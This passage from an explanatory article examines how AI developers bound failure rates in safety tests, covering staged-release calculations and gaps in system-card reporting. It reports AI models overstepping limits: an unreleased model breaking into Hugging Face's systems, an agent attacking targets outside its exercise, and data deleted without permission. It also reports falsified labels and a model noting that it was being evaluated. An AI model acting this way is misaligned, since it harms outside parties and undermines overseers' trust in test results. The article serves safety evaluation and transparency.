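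For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from simulations or from a separate safety system. A system that only has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop can be simple enough to build without machine learning and verify by conventional methods. The closest equivalent for an AI agent might be a sandbox that blocks access to certain systems, or a fixed rule that requires a person to approve every payment. A language model's own refusals are much harder to verify, so 90% confidence that they almost never fail would need strong independent evidence.

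The method also can't support a claim stricter than the goal. If the assessor's only belief is about a failure rate of one in 100 million, even a trillion test cases without a failure won't establish a rate of one in a billion.

### Letting early use earn later use

Developers can also make the smaller claim that a serious mishap is unlikely during the next stage of use, rather than show that the model's failure rate is acceptable for its whole lifetime. If that stage goes well, its results support a larger one. Bishop and colleagues work out how quickly such a staged release can grow.

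The simplest version starts with a probability P that the system has no fault that could ever cause this kind of mishap. Suppose it has completed some amount of operation without one, and the next stage is r times as large. The probability that the next stage will also be free of mishaps is at least the lowest value of:

[P + (1 − P) × x^(1 + r)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Here x is the probability that a faulty system would have completed the past operation without a mishap. Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that gives the worst result. That value represents a fault that causes mishaps rarely enough to have stayed hidden so far but often enough to cause one in the next stage. With P = 90% and a next stage five times as large as all past operation, the worst value of x is about 69%, and the formula gives 94%.

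To have 95% confidence in the next stage, the assessor needs this much prior confidence:

| Size of the next stage, relative to all past use | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 50% |
| 1 times | 82% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 10 times | 93% |
| 100 times | 95% |

Suppose a developer has 92% prior confidence that its new AI agent will never damage a system it has no permission to touch. The agent completes 100,000 tasks in a closely monitored trial without causing such damage. The developer can then be 95% confident that the agent will cause none in the next 500,000 tasks. If it causes none, the developer can have the same confidence about a further three million tasks and, if those also go well, about 18 million more. With only 50% prior confidence, each stage could add just a fifth of the total so far, and getting from 100,000 tasks to 21.6 million would take 30 stages instead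 of three.

There is no evidence from earlier use for the first 100,000 tasks. Their risk could be as high as 8%, so the trial should be small and the developer should be able to stop the agent quickly.

Growth also shortens the time each stage covers. At 92% prior confidence, a year without a mishap supports five more years if use stays constant. If use grows steadily from zero, the same year supports only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years. If use doubles every month, as it might for a popular AI product, the supported period stays at about 2.6 months however long the product has been on the market. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five industrial vehicles run for two years without a mishap, which would support another ten years with the same fleet. Adding ten vehicles a month cuts this to ten months, while adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

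It is hard to believe that a language model has no chance of failing. Bishop and colleagues show that the calculation still works approximately if the prior confidence is in a tiny failure rate rather than zero, as long as that rate adds little risk. Suppose the developer is 92% confident that the agent fails in at most one in a billion tasks. Over 18 million tasks, that rate adds a risk of up to 2%. The next stage would have 108 million tasks, and even an agent within that rate could have a 10% chance of a mishap, so the developer could no longer claim 95% confidence.

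After a mishap, the method no longer gives any confidence in further safe use, and the developer needs a different method. That seems appropriate in the early stages for a failure as serious as an agent breaking into another company's systems.

### Whether the record still applies

A period of operation without mishaps is evidence of safety only if the developer would have noticed a mishap. Constantin reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on that model. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A staged release depends on this kind of prior belief about a model's abilities, and here the mistaken belief also left OpenAI without the monitoring that could have revealed the mistake. OpenAI now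 requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which uses about 20% more computing power.

Safe results at one stage of release also support moving to the next only if the two stages are similar. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes different safeguards for research, use by its own staff, and public release. A million safe tasks for staff would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when members of the public try to misuse it. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users and offers the same model to everyone else as Claude Fable 5.1, with stronger safeguards. A good record among vetted users doesn't automatically apply to the public version, because both the users and the safeguards are different.

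Updates are an even bigger problem for AI models. Chambers, a systems engineer, argues that every changed line of code or neural network parameter invalidates safety claims based on earlier operation. His example is a single faulty firewall rule that caused a global outage at the internet company Cloudflare in 2019. Strigini agrees that systems rarely stay the same, but defends calculations that assume they do, because a claim that fails even under that favorable assumption is certainly too optimistic.

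Bishop and colleagues allow evidence from an older version to count if the developer can convincingly show that the change didn't make the system less safe. A non-inferiority test for a failure that occurs once in a billion tasks would need billions of cases, so the developer would have to argue from the change itself instead. That may be possible for a new rule that only blocks additional actions, but retraining can alter a model's behavior in unintended ways.

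Without such an argument, each new version has to start again with a small trial. If every stage takes a month and the developer retrains the agent every two months, no version will have completed more than 600,000 tasks before the next one replaces it, even if the product has completed millions over the years.

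## How developers report uncertainty, and what a full report would contain

Outsiders can calculate a bound for a released model only if its developer publishes enough about the tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has nine tables of rates for harmful requests, child safety, mental health and elections. They contain 117 rates for this model and earlier ones. Of these, 82 have a plus-or-minus figure, and the 35 without one are all exactly 0% or 100%.

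### Perfect scores and impossible values

The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero for a perfect score, which is obviously wrong. Leaving the margin out avoids printing that number, but readers may conclude that the result has no uncertainty. In the table for single election requests, 14 of the 18 rates have no margin. Several of these are scores of 100% on 300 harmful requests, and each is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%.

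For most of the other tests, the tables omit the number of cases, so readers can't calculate the bound directly. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 100% of single requests that posed a risk of suicide or self-harm. The only clue to the size of the test is the result through the API, 99.30% (± 0.34%), a margin consistent with about 2,300 independent responses. If the claude.ai test was the same size, the upper bound on the failure rate there is about 0.13%. But the results combine several languages. If the 2,300 responses came from about 330 prompts, each in seven languages, and the model always treated all translations of a prompt alike, the bound would be 0.9%.

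Ten of the 82 margins extend below 0% or above 100%. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.98% (± 0.05%) of harmful requests about children, which gives an upper limit of 100.03%. Through the API, Claude Opus 5 refused 0.01% (± 0.02%) of harmless requests about eating, which gives a lower limit of -0.01%. As with the election score of 99.67% (± 0.66%), the usual formula doesn't work this close to 0% or 100%, and the other end of each interval is also too optimistic.

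The table captions give neither a confidence level nor a method for calculating the margins. For its general methodology, Anthropic refers readers to the earlier card for Opus 5. The election results make it possible to work out the formula, because the number of prompts is known:

| Failures in 300 | Published margin | Usual formula with 1.96 | Same formula with Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 0.66 | ± 0.65 | ± 0.66 |
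| 2 | ± 0.93 | ± 0.92 | ± 0.93 |

Student's t is a standard adjustment that widens an interval slightly because the spread of the results is itself an estimate. The margins are therefore probably 95% intervals that treat the 300 prompts as independent. The developer could have stated this in the card in one sentence.

Some of the margins are harder to explain. On the main test of harmful requests, Fable 5.1's margin was 0.73 points through the API and 0.08 on claude.ai. Under the usual formula, the first margin corresponds to about 3,600 independent cases and the second to about 28,000. The API margin for Opus 5 corresponds to about 53,000. Anthropic may have run far fewer cases in one setting than in another, or it may have adjusted for related cases in only some of the calculations. Publishing the case counts would show which explanation is right.

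### What "comparable" means

Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately throughout 60% (± 14%) of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 54% (± 14%) for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic describes their overall performance in this area as comparable.

The margins of error are consistent with about 50 conversations per model, which would mean 30 appropriate conversations for Mythos 5.1 and 27 for Mythos 5. The six-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so Mythos 5.1 could be anywhere from 25 points better to 13 points worse. The result shows neither that safety changed nor that the models are about equally safe. Anthropic would need about 1,200 independent conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of ruling out a decline of more than five points if the two were equally safe.

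Even the 19-point margin may be too small. Policy experts write a description of each simulated user, and another Claude model plays that user. In a new test on influence operations, Anthropic generated ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. If Anthropic built the self-harm test the same way, its 50 conversations came from only five scenarios. A correlation of 0.3 between conversations from the same scenario would then nearly double the margins.

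On child safety in longer conversations, Mythos 5.1 scored 84% (± 6%) through the API and Mythos 5 scored 89% (± 5%). Anthropic correctly notes that the difference is within the margin of error. But the results are compatible with anything from a 13-point decline to a three-point improvement, so they are weak evidence that safety did not decline. Mythos 5.1's score is also the lowest of the five API scores in that table.

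A small test can still detect a large effect. With the standing instructions on claude.ai, the self-harm score rose from 60% to 94%, or from about 30 appropriate conversations out of 50 to about 47. The 34-point improvement has a margin of error of about 15 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Anthropic changed those instructions before launch to fix weaknesses that its experts had found in this area. The card doesn't specify whether the same conversations helped reveal those weaknesses. If they did, the score would look better than it would on new conversations.

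### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is clearer about some of its intervals. It gives intervals at a stated 95% confidence level for Astra's results on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This makes it easier to tell whether Astra has become harder to attack in general or has only learned to resist a familiar attacker.

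OpenAI also explains which of its alignment tests it built after Astra had finished training. In a different test, developed after the break-in at Hugging Face, Astra did not try to attack two tempting targets outside its assigned task. OpenAI warned that this result didn't establish how the model would behave elsewhere. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of such limitations and recorded the change in a public log. It later used the log to report a misconfigured health test and the corrected scores. Such a log lets readers see when a number has changed and why.

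Other results in the card are less informative. A table of harmful outcomes in simulated workplaces gives only percentages, several of them 0.0%, without counts or intervals. Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases without a policy telling it when to ask for approval, and in 0.3% with the policy. The policy was meant to make the model safer, so the simplest explanation is that the true rate was above zero in both tests. With the policy, the four models' rates were 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.6% and 1.0%, which are consistent with one, one, two and three failures in about 310 cases each. A test of that size with no failures would give an upper bound of about 1% on the true rate, which is more useful than 0.0%.

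OpenAI's best-documented result comes from rerunning 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI reports this as a 53% reduction. Because it also published the counts, readers can calculate the uncertainty themselves. If the tasks are independent, the upper bound on Astra's rate of flags is 0.084%, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. The improvement is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain.

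How well these flags reflect real misbehavior depends on the monitor's accuracy, and OpenAI gives no error rate alongside them. If 20 of the flags on each model were false alarms, the real counts would be 14 and 53, a reduction of 74%. Missed cases could also change the result, especially if one model's misbehavior was harder to detect.

Outside testers provided counts for several results in the same card. The UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which Astra appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Two failures in 500 give an upper bound of about 1.3% on the failure rate, if the runs are independent.

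Apollo Research, another outside group, had Astra label data in a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause. For the second result, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification, but the bound applies only to this task, because all 20,000 runs repeated it. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning contained mentions of being evaluated in 41–51% of samples, depending on its level of reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

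### Counts, intervals and history compared

The two cards have different strengths:

| What readers need | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Case counts | Given for the election prompts and some other tests, but not for most rates on harmful requests | Given for the rerun coding tasks and several outside tests, but not for the workplace tests |
| Intervals | On most safety rates, but not on perfect scores or a test of social bias | At 95% for the fixed jailbreak set; none in the workplace table |
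| Grader accuracy | Grading of harmful requests described as conservative; no error rates with the scores | No error rate with the misbehavior flags |
| History of the test set | States when the election set was introduced; notes that routine updates changed older models' scores | Identifies tests built after training and prompts from an attacker not used in training |

Both developers explain some limits on comparing their scores. Anthropic grades each subject by different rules and warns against comparing scores for longer conversations across subjects. OpenAI built many of its prompts around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates on those prompts don't describe ordinary traffic. These warnings are useful, but readers still need to know how many test cases were used.

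Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports safety results as changes from the previous model, such as +0.10%. A change of 0.10 percentage points would double a failure rate of 0.1% but would hardly matter if the rate were 10%. Without the underlying rate, readers can't compare the model's failure rate with a tolerable one or calculate a bound on it. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents, noted in 2025 that Google also gave no absolute numbers for its policy tests of the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro.

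*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because the tests relied on internal software, large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to the public. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. They said Anthropic revealed more than its competitors about test questions in its training data, but had stopped disclosing some of those details.

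Simula also criticized Anthropic for reporting safety declines under reassuring headlines. The later Fable 5.1 card does better. Its opening summary describes the safety results as mixed and acknowledges that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. A frank summary like this can help hurried readers more than a precise margin deep in the report.

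Developers have good reasons to keep some prompts private. Published prompts can end up in training data, and prompts from real conversations may contain personal information. Anthropic says it uses a grading method that protects privacy when it samples real requests. But developers can publish the number of cases, the confidence level and the grader's error rates without revealing any prompts.

### Reporting the versions that failed

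A system card usually describes the released model, but earlier versions matter too, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how an outside tester can report them. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access to the model on October 26. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout the testing. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and had received updated versions by November 6. The updated variant without the filters refused every request in the test.

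SecureBio reported the whole sequence of results, so readers know that OpenAI had seen the first findings before supplying the variant that got a perfect score. They wouldn't have known this if SecureBio had reported only the last result. The second result shows that the update worked on this task. Since the first result led to the update, the usual bound for a clean test doesn't apply to the second unless SecureBio used new requests that OpenAI couldn't have trained on.

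The full history also records what went well. The outside test found a problem, OpenAI changed the model, and the production safeguards covered the gap in the meantime. A developer that publishes only the final score, perhaps for fear of embarrassment, leaves out part of the evidence that its testing can find problems.

### Duties and advice

The most detailed US federal guidance on this kind of testing is voluntary, so a developer that ignores it may report its results badly without breaking a rule. NIST announced the initial public draft of the guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, with comments due by March 31. The draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. It is aimed mainly at technical staff who evaluate AI systems, including developers and outside testers. NIST described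 the practices as preliminary and asked which of them were already established.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial tests. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign it commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is correct for the test itself, which problems such as small samples and grading errors can undermine. External validity means the result carries over to real use. The Code doesn't specify how many test cases to run or which type of uncertainty interval to report.

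Developers that sign the Code also commit to sending the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model before putting it on the market, so a regulator may see details that the public doesn't. Anthropic says it meets its obligations under the Code and California's frontier AI law through its Frontier Compliance Framework. Neither the European duty to document tests nor the NIST draft guarantees that a public system card will contain the figures needed to check a bound.

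### A full report of one test

A complete report of one safety test could fit on a page. In an invented example, a developer wants to show that its model and filters together give usable help with fewer than 1% of users' hacking requests. It draws 1,000 such requests at random from the previous month's traffic, one per user. A grader flags four of the responses, and human reviewers check those four and confirm one failure.

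The developer has also measured how many failures the grader misses. Before the test, it gave the grader 100 responses that people had already judged to be failures, and the grader caught 98. To combine the two sources of uncertainty, the developer splits the 5% chance of error equally between them:

1. With 97.5% confidence, failures that the grader catches occur in at most 0.56% of responses.
2. With 97.5% confidence, the grader catches at least 93% of failures.
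3. Dividing 0.56% by 0.93 gives an upper bound of 0.60% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence overall.

By the same calculation, the model could have had up to three confirmed failures and still passed. With four, the bound would have been 1.1%. The calculation assumes that the new model's failures are no harder for the grader to catch than the 100 it graded before, and the report should state this assumption too.

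The table sets this report beside the public record for Mythos 5.1's election test through the API, which Anthropic published as 99.67% (± 0.66%):

| Item | Invented report | Mythos 5.1 election test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1% of hacking requests get usable help | The model follows the election policy; no limit given |
| Population | Users' hacking requests in one month | Prompts based on patterns in real use; selection method unknown |
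| Cases and clusters | 1,000 requests from 1,000 users, one response each | 300 prompts; shared templates or writers unknown |
| Failures | 1 | 1, inferred from the percentage |
| Bound and method | 0.60%, Clopper-Pearson, adjusted for missed failures | Margin of 0.66 points, method not given; Clopper-Pearson bound of 1.6% |
| Grader errors | Caught 98 of 100 known failures; people checked all flags | Unknown |
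| Metrics and versions | One of four tests, all of which must pass; one final version | One of 26 rates for this model in the nine tables; versions tried unknown |
| Reuse of the set | First use; set then retired | In use since Claude Opus 4.7; effect on training unknown |
| Stopping rule | 1,000 cases fixed beforehand; at most three failures allowed | Same number of prompts for each model; no pass mark given |

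The unknown entries could change the conclusion. If the 300 prompts came from 30 templates with a correlation of 0.1 within each, and the grader caught only 80% of failures, the approximate upper bound would rise from 1.6% to nearly 4%. There is no particular reason to think either is true of Anthropic's test, but the published figures don't rule either out.

The uncertainty from the test set's unknown history is harder to quantify. Anthropic had used the set on at least four earlier models, and the bound holds only if those results did not influence Mythos 5.1.

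With the information now public, Anthropic could have reported the result like this:

> Claude Mythos 5.1 failed on one of 300 harmful election prompts sent through the API. If the prompts are independent random draws from a defined population, the grader misses no failures, and earlier results on this set did not influence the model, then its failure rate on that population is below 1.6% at 95% confidence (one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound). We based the prompts on patterns in real use and have tested at least four earlier models on them.
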